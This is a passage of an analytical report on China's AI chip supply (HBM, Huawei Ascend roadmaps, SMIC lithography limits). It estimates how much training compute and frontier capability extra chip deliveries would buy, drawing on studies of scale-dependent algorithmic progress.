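The foreign HBM stockpile should run out in 2026, so Chinese factories first have to replace that supply. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had already delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, then 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

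Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips Huawei can make with Chinese HBM alone will rise from about 120,000 H200-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Huawei's total output would grow much more slowly than this eightfold increase, which starts from a very low level of Chinese HBM production. Stacking the memory dies is a likely cause of delay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that warping, bonding faults and slow improvement in yields could limit supply even if CXMT makes good dies.

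SMIC expects the AI chip supply chain to stay tight through 2027, according to Pan and Baptista (2026). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, thinks memory supply will not catch up with demand until mid to late 2028, RYT9 reports.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027. It will have 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its speed on 8-bit numbers should roughly match the H200's. Huawei's 2025 roadmap had scheduled the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, so Huawei has brought at least one version of it forward. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should double performance again. These plans don't include production quantities.

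A better chip doesn't necessarily give the country more compute. The 960 uses the same manufacturing process as the 950, so Huawei has to get most of the improvement from larger dies or more of them. Each 960DT also needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. The memory for one 960DT, which has about the processing power of one H200, could instead supply three of those 950DTs, which together match 1.5 H200s. While memory is scarce, switching to the 960DT could therefore reduce total processing power, even if the new chip is easier to use for large models.

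Stan also reports that Huawei told some customers the 960DT would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules bar from sale to China. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei has designed its own HBM with twice as many data connections as the current standard and will present it in February 2027. Someone still has to manufacture that memory in large quantities.

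Epoch AI assumes that memory will still limit Huawei's output through 2028, but it expects weak chips to account for a growing share of the gap with Nvidia. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese supply provides in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times.

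### Older lithography machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print very fine circuits in a single exposure. Export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times. The extra steps slow production and probably reduce yields, according to a Commercial Times report cited by TrendForce (2025). SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Its next process should be only about 20 per cent denser.

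Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to work around the lack of these machines by stacking one logic die on another, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030. Large stacked dies are especially hard to make. If an 800-square-millimetre die has a 12 per cent yield, both dies will work in only about 1 per cent of random pairs, before losses in bonding.

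China can still expand chip production with DUV machines if it can get enough of them. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* reports a forecast that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE will start volume production of advanced DUV machines around the end of 2026, and that SiCarrier, which Huawei launched, will follow in 2028. The forecasters think lithography will then no longer limit Chinese production of memory and older logic chips. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic, because toolmakers need time to increase production and chipmakers need time to learn to use the machines. The proposed MATCH Act in the United States could also cut off China's supply of foreign DUV machines before Chinese replacements are ready.

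### Checking the hundredfold claim

The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei could increase its chip production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much compute as Nvidia. The table lists the Council's scenarios alongside Epoch AI's later estimates, with H200-equivalents in brackets.

| Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
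| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 400,000 (320,000) | 1 million (650,000) | 2 million (1 million) | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 800,000 (640,000) | 2 million (1.3 million) | 4 million (2 million) | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 800,000 (up to 640,000) | 1.5 million (880,000) | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | 240,000 (120,000) | – | (just under 1 million) |

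If Huawei's output rose a hundredfold from 800,000 chips, it would make 80 million, or about 40 million H200-equivalents if they were all Ascend 950s. The Council estimates that 4 million chips would equal 2 per cent of Nvidia's 2027 output, which implies that Nvidia would make about 100 million H200-equivalents that year. Huawei's output would then be 40 per cent of Nvidia's, as claimed. However, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H200-equivalents in 2026 and to approach 100 million only in 2028. If Nvidia makes about 48 million in 2027, a hundredfold rise would take Huawei's output to more than 80 per cent of Nvidia's.

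The claim therefore depends on a very high forecast for Nvidia. The broader point is still correct, because Huawei's chip count grew in 2026 but did not double, and Huawei's compute is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

More optimistic analysts forecast the number of chips more accurately. The Council called 800,000 chips for 2025 "very aggressive", but Epoch AI now gives that figure. Huawei also seems to have exceeded its earlier plan for 2026. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* cites a Bloomberg report of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 two-die chips. In total compute, however, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is closer to the Council's median scenario than to its high one.

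Other optimistic forecasts depended on unproven factories. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* included a 2025 prediction that SMIC could make millions of Ascends with a yield of only 20 per cent. At that yield, 10,000 wafers a month would give just under 1 million 910Cs a year, so making millions would have required SMIC to devote a large part of its advanced capacity to Huawei. SemiAnalysis also thought Huawei's own plants could rival SMIC's capacity by 2026. In August 2026 James still described SMIC as China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process, although plants that serve only Huawei might not count as foundries.

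To estimate a capability jump, it is better to compare domestic production with China's existing stock of chips than with Nvidia's output. China had roughly 1.9 million H200-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Adding 1.1 million from its own factories would increase that stock by almost 60 per cent in a year.

### How sudden a ramp could be

The scarcest input limits how many chips China can make. Suppose it has enough logic dies for 3 million chips a year, packaging for 2 million and memory for 1 million, so it can make only 1 million. Doubling the memory supply would double output, but tripling it would add nothing further because packaging would limit output to 2 million.

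Memory is the input most likely to produce such a step. An early SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, was that Huawei could have 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only enough HBM to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so the leftover dies would be enough for another 450,000 to 550,000 chips. If HBM then became available, Huawei could finish those chips without waiting for new wafers. Observers might mistake this for a huge expansion of Chinese manufacturing, even though the dies had been accumulating for a year. Output would fall once the spare dies ran out.

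Even with unlimited memory, SMIC's capacity would soon limit chip production. Epoch AI considers a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply in 2028, and estimates that Huawei's output would reach about 11 million H200-equivalents. If those chips were Ascend 950s with a 35 per cent yield, SMIC would need about 72,000 wafers a month to make them, well above its entire advanced capacity in 2025. Higher yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but yields usually improve over many production runs.

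New factories could bring fast growth later in the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H200-equivalents, compared with just under 1 million made with Chinese HBM in 2028. Output would multiply by about 3.5 to 4.3 each year, roughly as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs has grown since 2018. This expansion would be spread over two years and would be visible first in memory production. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong, equal to about eight months of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, could arrive much faster.

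## Whether efficiency methods found under scarcity work on large clusters

Chinese laboratories have spent years getting more out of limited hardware. The formula for effective compute, A × C, holds only if their efficiency gains would be just as large on a much bigger cluster, and they may not be.

### How a gain can depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If an old algorithm needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C ÷ f(C).

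Researchers usually compare algorithms by their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. No model can get below a certain floor, because language is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of training compute:

loss above the floor = a × C^(−α).

A larger exponent α means that extra compute reduces the loss faster. Setting the losses of the two algorithms equal gives

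f(C) = k × C^(1 − α_old ÷ α_new),

where k is a constant. If the exponents are the same, f doesn't change with compute. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, f keeps growing.

The main example is the change from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language model before 2017, processes text one word at a time. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares all the words in a passage in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues fitted scaling exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The efficiency gain from switching to Transformers, f, therefore grows as C^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

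For a laboratory that already uses Transformers, quadrupling compute gives the same improvement as increasing LSTM compute about 6.9 times (4^(0.093 ÷ 0.067)). Measured against other Transformers, the increase is still only fourfold. Whether a method seems to improve with scale therefore depends on what it is compared with.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues earlier estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where those gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, in which they swapped one component of a small Transformer for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed. Each swap increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The largest increase, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers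 in a stable range back to its older position. Using an older optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) increased compute by a factor of 1.67.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, along with the gain from replacing LSTMs, they would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the floor. The advantage rose to 29 times at a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to 2017 training budgets, it is about 77 times.

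The other scale-dependent change was in how laboratories divided compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 study recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small runs but much more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over an LSTM at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Switching to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total when measured in logarithms, the usual way to divide up factors that multiply.

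These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times larger than that of runs in the experiments' range. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. If the difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to match the results at 10^16 operations. Scale-dependent changes still contributed most of the gain in these sensitivity tests, so that finding is much more reliable than the estimate of 3,360.

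### Why scarcity cuts both ways

New chips make known methods more valuable if the benefits of those methods grow with scale. Chinese laboratories already use Transformers and the Chinchilla result because both are public. With the fitted scaling exponents, quadrupling compute cuts a Transformer's loss above the irreducible floor by 12 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for an LSTM.

But one delivery of chips is small compared with the roughly ten-millionfold growth in training compute over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tested an early-style Transformer without several later improvements and found an exponent of 0.089. The difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would change the benefit of a fourfold inflow by only about 6 per cent. Even an advantage as big as the Transformer's over the LSTM would change it by a factor of 1.7. Scale dependence could therefore make a jump somewhat larger or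 smaller, but a modest inflow probably still wouldn't produce an enormous gain.

Scarcity also makes it harder to find new methods whose benefits depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. One was sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier words. The table gives each method's compute-equivalent gain over a plain model of the same size, so a figure below 1 means the method wasted compute.

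| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last two combined with FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues tested efficiency methods on two models, one roughly twice the size of the other. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test would have rejected sparse attention, which DeepSeek now uses in its largest models, and overestimated the combined package, whose gain fell by almost half at the larger size. The researchers call the methods in that package compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, but their figures suggest that the benefit shrinks as models grow. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped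 after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training. At the larger size, the final losses also put both attention methods slightly ahead of the plain model, but the calculated gains of just under 1 imply that they were slightly behind.

Chinese laboratories can run far larger tests than these. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10^25 operations. Scarcity would therefore prevent the discovery of a method only if it starts to help at even larger scales, or if its benefits are too small to notice in the trial runs DeepSeek has enough compute to do.

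Once a laboratory had the chips, it might quite easily find methods whose advantage grows with scale, because researchers need less skill to notice a larger advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithms also improve more slowly for laboratories whose compute is not growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of Gundlach and colleagues as gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If a restricted laboratory's algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, a fourfold inflow of compute would equal more than three years of its earlier progress, compared with 15 months at the threefold rate assumed earlier. The 1.5-fold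 rate is an extreme case, because Chinese laboratories train at scales far closer to the frontier than to those small experiments.

### Whether laboratories find the methods they need

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of progress. In the usual one,

capability = A × C.

In their extreme version of scale dependence,

capability = min(A, C) × C,

where min means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only if the laboratory has enough compute to use them.

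Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a laboratory has excellent algorithms (A = 9) but little compute (C = 1). If C rises to 4, capability rises fourfold in the usual model, from 9 to 36. In the extreme model it rises sixteenfold, from 1 to 16, because the new chips also let the laboratory use algorithms it previously lacked the compute for. This is the strongest kind of hardware overhang. Once C passes 9, the algorithms become the limit, and capability rises only in proportion to compute.

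The example assumes that the laboratory has already discovered algorithms it can't use. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this would usually happen. They suggest that AI developers may have found methods that work at large scale because their compute was growing. A laboratory with no prospect of more chips has little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. It would look for ways to improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Its algorithms might work very well on its old cluster but gain less than expected from a new one.

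There is some evidence that scarcity has shifted research in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, researchers there gave relatively more attention to compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. These methods mainly make existing models cheaper to use. The study shows only an association, and companies might have wanted cheaper inference anyway as their products gained users.

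Some methods that help with small compute budgets may become harmful with large ones. Forethought cites a paper in which removing low-quality text from training data improved small runs, but not filtering at all worked better with enough compute. A laboratory that kept filtering on a bigger cluster would waste some of its new compute until it tested the method again.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have specialised in small runs, though. For V4 it adopted a new way to pass information between a model's layers. This method had made training unstable when many layers were stacked, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a constraint that solves this by stopping signals from growing as they pass through the layers. DeepSeek worked on this problem of large models while American chips were restricted.

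### How much compute matters in finished models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A regression related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explains 80–90 per cent of performance. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the best model in the study's first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in its last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5 between the same two models.

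Efficiency matters most for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score.

These results don't make DeepSeek look exceptional. Its models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, a difference that was not statistically significant, while Microsoft's were about 60 times as efficient. In a separate regression on 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficients suggest that DeepSeek was about as efficient as Google and about seven times as efficient as Meta. DeepSeek therefore looked much more impressive when people compared it with Meta's Llama than it would have beside Google's models.

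The results support the view that a laboratory can't reach the frontier through efficiency alone and would gain a lot from more chips. They don't show whether DeepSeek's methods work better or worse at larger scale. The regression uses one efficiency factor for all of a developer's models, so if a method works better in larger runs, the regression will attribute much of its benefit to compute.

The data also end in early 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which do much of their computation at inference. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of training compute for some closed models, but scaling was still the main source of frontier progress when they excluded those estimates.

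### Which of DeepSeek's methods would carry over

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek designed its V3 model around the H800. Some of the methods reduce the work needed on any chip, and others make up for the H800's slow links.

| Method | Main benefit | Likely value on more and better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse expert layers | Fewer operations per token | Grows with scale |
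| Compressed attention memory | Less memory during inference | Remains, especially with long texts |
| 8-bit training | Less memory and faster arithmetic | Stays about the same |
| Communication scheduling | Less time waiting for data | Shrinks as links get faster |
| Limits on where tokens are sent | Less network traffic | Mostly disappears |

Sparse expert layers matter most for the size of a jump. They divide part of the model into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for each token.

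The advantage of sparse models over dense ones probably grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compared more than 300 trained models and found that this advantage follows a power law, exceeding a factor of seven for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues had relied on older studies and treated the gain from sparse experts as a constant factor of no more than two. If the newer result is right, they underestimated how much of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

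Researchers at Google, who had plenty of hardware, developed much of the sparse-experts method. A shortage of hardware later made it attractive to DeepSeek. American laboratories can use it too.

Sparse experts also benefit from better hardware. The experts sit on different chips, so the system must send each token's data across the network and back. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this limits V3 to 67 tokens a second per user on a network like DeepSeek's. On Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system with much faster links, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but they show that a method popular with laboratories short of chips can run much faster on hardware those laboratories aren't allowed to buy.

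Compressed attention memory shrinks the key-value cache. DeepSeek-V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The method isn't tied to Nvidia chips, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) treats DeepSeek's methods as a useful guide for running the same models on Huawei's system. DeepSeek has since shrunk the cache further. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes storing the main cache in 4-bit numbers. These savings help inference much more than the main training run.

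Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halves the memory that parameters need. Hopper chips can also do twice as many 8-bit operations a second. The gain is useful on a cluster of any size, but it can't grow much beyond a factor of two. V4 stores the parameters of its experts in 4-bit numbers, although current hardware doesn't process them faster. DeepSeek thinks future chips could be a third more efficient at processing them, so this method may help more after a hardware upgrade.

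DeepSeek's communication scheduling was mainly a response to the H800's slower links between neighbouring chips, which run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 on the unrestricted version. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips because that requires constant exchanges of data. It also had chips process one batch while data for another was being transferred.

Suppose each step takes 10 milliseconds of calculation and 8 of communication. Done in sequence, they take 18 milliseconds. Overlapping them perfectly cuts this to 10, which is 1.8 times as fast. Links 2.25 times as fast would cut communication to about 3.6 milliseconds, so overlapping would reduce the total from 13.6 milliseconds to 10, which is 1.36 times as fast. A laboratory that already hides all its communication would get no extra speed from the faster links. The H800 and H200 have the same processor,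 so the better DeepSeek's workaround is, the less DeepSeek gains from replacing an H800 with an H200, though it would still benefit from having more chips.

DeepSeek has already dropped one of these workarounds. V3 limited how many servers each token's data could travel to, which reduced network traffic but also restricted the choice of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that engineers removed this limit in the newer model after redesigning how they divide the work between chips. A laboratory can stop using methods that only compensate for weak hardware, so these methods are unlikely to hold it back for long.

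### An experiment that would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. To test the effect of scarcity, a laboratory could compare DeepSeek's full set of methods with those of a developer that has plenty of chips. It would train models with each set at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, using the same data and tuning each set separately at every scale. It would then fit a curve to each set of results and compare the exponents.

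If the exponents were equal, the compute-equivalent gain between the two would be constant, as the formula A × C assumes. If DeepSeek's exponent were smaller, its methods would become relatively less effective as clusters grew, and extra chips would close less of the capability gap than expected from their number. Removing one method at a time would show which was responsible. Repeating some runs with slower links between chips would distinguish methods that reduce the work required from those that compensate for weak hardware.

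A big laboratory could afford the main runs. If each chip averages 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, the eight runs would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, roughly half what DeepSeek reported for training V3. At the H200 rental price that Khan and colleagues used, those hours would cost a little over $4 million. Tuning and the extra comparisons could easily multiply that cost.

The laboratory would also have to test the models after reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better at larger scales, because a model learns little from problems it almost never solves. However, it found no study that measures how the gain changes with compute. Two sets of methods could have identical loss curves but produce models that differ considerably in mathematics or programming.

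## How much capability a given number of chips would buy

Ten thousand H200s are enough to repeat the largest Chinese training runs that outsiders have estimated. The 600,000 reported in Hong Kong could in theory match the largest American run. But capability rises much more slowly than compute. On most current estimates, a laboratory that multiplied its compute by 3.5 would gain about three to seven months of progress at the frontier.

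### How large a training run the chips allow

An H200 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a laboratory gets 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. With 10,000 chips, its training compute is

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

Total operations grow in proportion to the number of chips. A US allowance of 75,000 chips gives 2.6 × 10^26 operations, and the Hong Kong stockpile gives 2 × 10^27.

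*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Ryan Cunningham, 2026) estimates the training compute of two recent Chinese models from the number of parameters each uses per token and the number of tokens it was trained on. Meituan disclosed both figures for LongCat-2.0, which was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Moonshot didn't disclose the number of training tokens for Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumes it was the same. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate a slightly higher compute figure for an older Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus.

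The largest American run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates the largest run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 operations and thinks it was probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Training run | Operations | H200s needed to do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2,900 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7,000 |
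| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10,500 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 |
| Largest American run of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 380,000 |

These are rough figures. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Chinese companies may also have done larger training runs that no outsider has measured.

Still, the Chinese runs are surprisingly small. Kimi K3 needed the equivalent of 7,000 H200s for 100 days, less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.9 million H200-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, so the national stock of chips can't have limited it. Many of those chips belong to other companies or are used to serve customers, and Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*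 reports that MiniMax and Zhipu fit this pattern.

The 100-day assumption is therefore a little generous, as it gives the final run 27 per cent of the cluster's annual computing capacity.

### Converting extra compute into months

Let k be the factor by which a delivery multiplies a laboratory's compute, and G the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year. In m months the frontier grows by a factor of G^(m/12). Setting this equal to k gives

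months gained = 12 × ln k ÷ ln G,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, G is 12, and a 3.5-fold increase in compute is worth 6 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, G is 40 and the same increase is worth 4 months. The laboratory's new model is equally good in both cases, but leaders with faster-improving algorithms need less time to multiply their own effective compute by 3.5.

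The result depends heavily on what k measures. The factor of 3.5 applies to a year's additions to China's chips. Adding 900,000 H200s to China's whole stock at the end of 2025 would multiply that stock by only about 1.5, a gain of 2 months if G is 12 and 1.3 months if G is 40.

This probably understates the gain, because Huawei's chips do worse in training than their peak speeds suggest. Cunningham estimates that a GB300, the version of Nvidia's B300 sold in large linked systems, does as much training work as eight to ten Ascends, after allowing for failures and communication delays. A B300 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H200 on 8-bit numbers, so one H200 should do the training work of about four Ascends, compared with 1.25 to 2 based on peak speeds.

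A company with 125,000 Ascend 910Cs would have, on paper, the compute of 100,000 H200s, so 75,000 new H200s would multiply its compute by 1.75. If the Ascends do the training work of only 31,000 H200s, the same delivery would multiply its training capacity by 3.4. At a G of 12, the gain would then be 5.9 months instead of 2.7.

### Why compute doesn't fully explain the gap

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. By the formula, a Chinese laboratory that could use the chips at once could close a seven-month gap by multiplying its compute by 4.3 if G is 12, or by 8.6 if G is 40.

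But the same formula gives a much wider gap than Epoch AI measured. Grok 4 used about 21 times as much compute as Kimi K3, and Nesov's figure for the largest 2026 run is 54 times Kimi K3's compute. Those ratios correspond to gaps of 15 to 19 months at a G of 12, and 10 to 13 months at a G of 40.

Chinese laboratories may have used their compute well. They can also save compute by copying published methods and by training on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Or K3 may have used far more training data than Cunningham assumes. If distillation explains much of the difference, extra chips might help Chinese laboratories less as they approach the frontier, because fewer models would be better than their own and worth learning from.

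Grok 4 suggests that more compute doesn't guarantee a more capable model. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. At a G of 12, a fivefold difference in compute should have been worth nearly eight months of progress.

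### Current estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers broadly agree on how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate had a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about fivefold, while Genewein and colleagues use about fourfold.

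Algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate. The safety report cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year, but some estimates fall well outside it. At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds about 1.6 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates 6. Epoch AI's best guess is 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, about 60.

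Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach holds the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. Epoch AI thinks those gains could account for most of the progress. MIRI instead tracks how the least compute used to reach each level of capability falls over time. This measure can include savings from distillation, which help followers catch up but, as Epoch AI points out, don't let a laboratory reach a level that no model has reached before.

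The data are also thin. Treating the comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4 as a trend would imply that compute requirements fall fivefold a month, or about 240 million-fold a year, which is implausible. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, the stage after the main training run that includes reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year, so G is five times the rate of algorithmic progress.

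| Estimate | Algorithmic progress a year | G | Months gained from 1.5 times the compute | Months gained from 3.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 8 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 (1.9–37) | 18 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | 30 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 50 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| MIRI | 60 | 300 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The highest estimate of algorithmic progress is almost 40 times the lowest, but the months gained differ by less than a factor of three because the formula uses the logarithm of G. The months gained vary about as much depending on whether the chips multiply a laboratory's compute by 1.5 or by 3.5.

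### What the extra compute does for measured ability

A gain in months describes a laboratory's position relative to a moving frontier. Analysts can also estimate what the new model could do.

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If a model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its task length, or time horizon, is two hours. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how this length depends on training compute. They compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use the same algorithms, so the comparison separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. They found that task length is proportional to

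(training compute)^0.454.

Multiplying compute by 3.5 therefore multiplies task length by about 1.8. A model that could handle ten-hour tasks would handle 18-hour ones.

We can check the formula against METR's figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. A 1.8-fold increase equals 5.3 months of progress at the slower pace or 3.5 months at the faster one, both within the range in the table. The faster pace implies a G of about 70, so algorithms would be improving 14-fold a year if training compute grows fivefold a year.

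The exponent of 0.454 is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues used it to calculate the rate of algorithmic progress, and their 95 per cent interval for that rate is 1.9 to 37 times a year. If the exponent caused all of that uncertainty, and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the exponent would lie between about 0.25 and 0.58. Task length would then rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1.

Results for very large runs are even less certain. A straight line fits the 30 data points well, explaining 91 per cent of the variation within each group of results, but the trend flattens for the biggest models. Whitfill and colleagues think this may be because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of data. When they adjusted for this, the fit improved, but some flattening remained. Training the largest model in the study took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A 100-day run on 75,000 H200s would use seven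 times as many, and one on 600,000 would use more than 50 times as many.

Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one index that places models and tests on the same scale. Within three Llama families, a model's score rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of its training compute. The increase ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families. At the 0.168 rate, a 3.5-fold increase in compute adds 0.21 units, about the difference between GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

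| Increase in compute | Factor by which task length rises | Units gained on the index | Months of frontier progress on the index |
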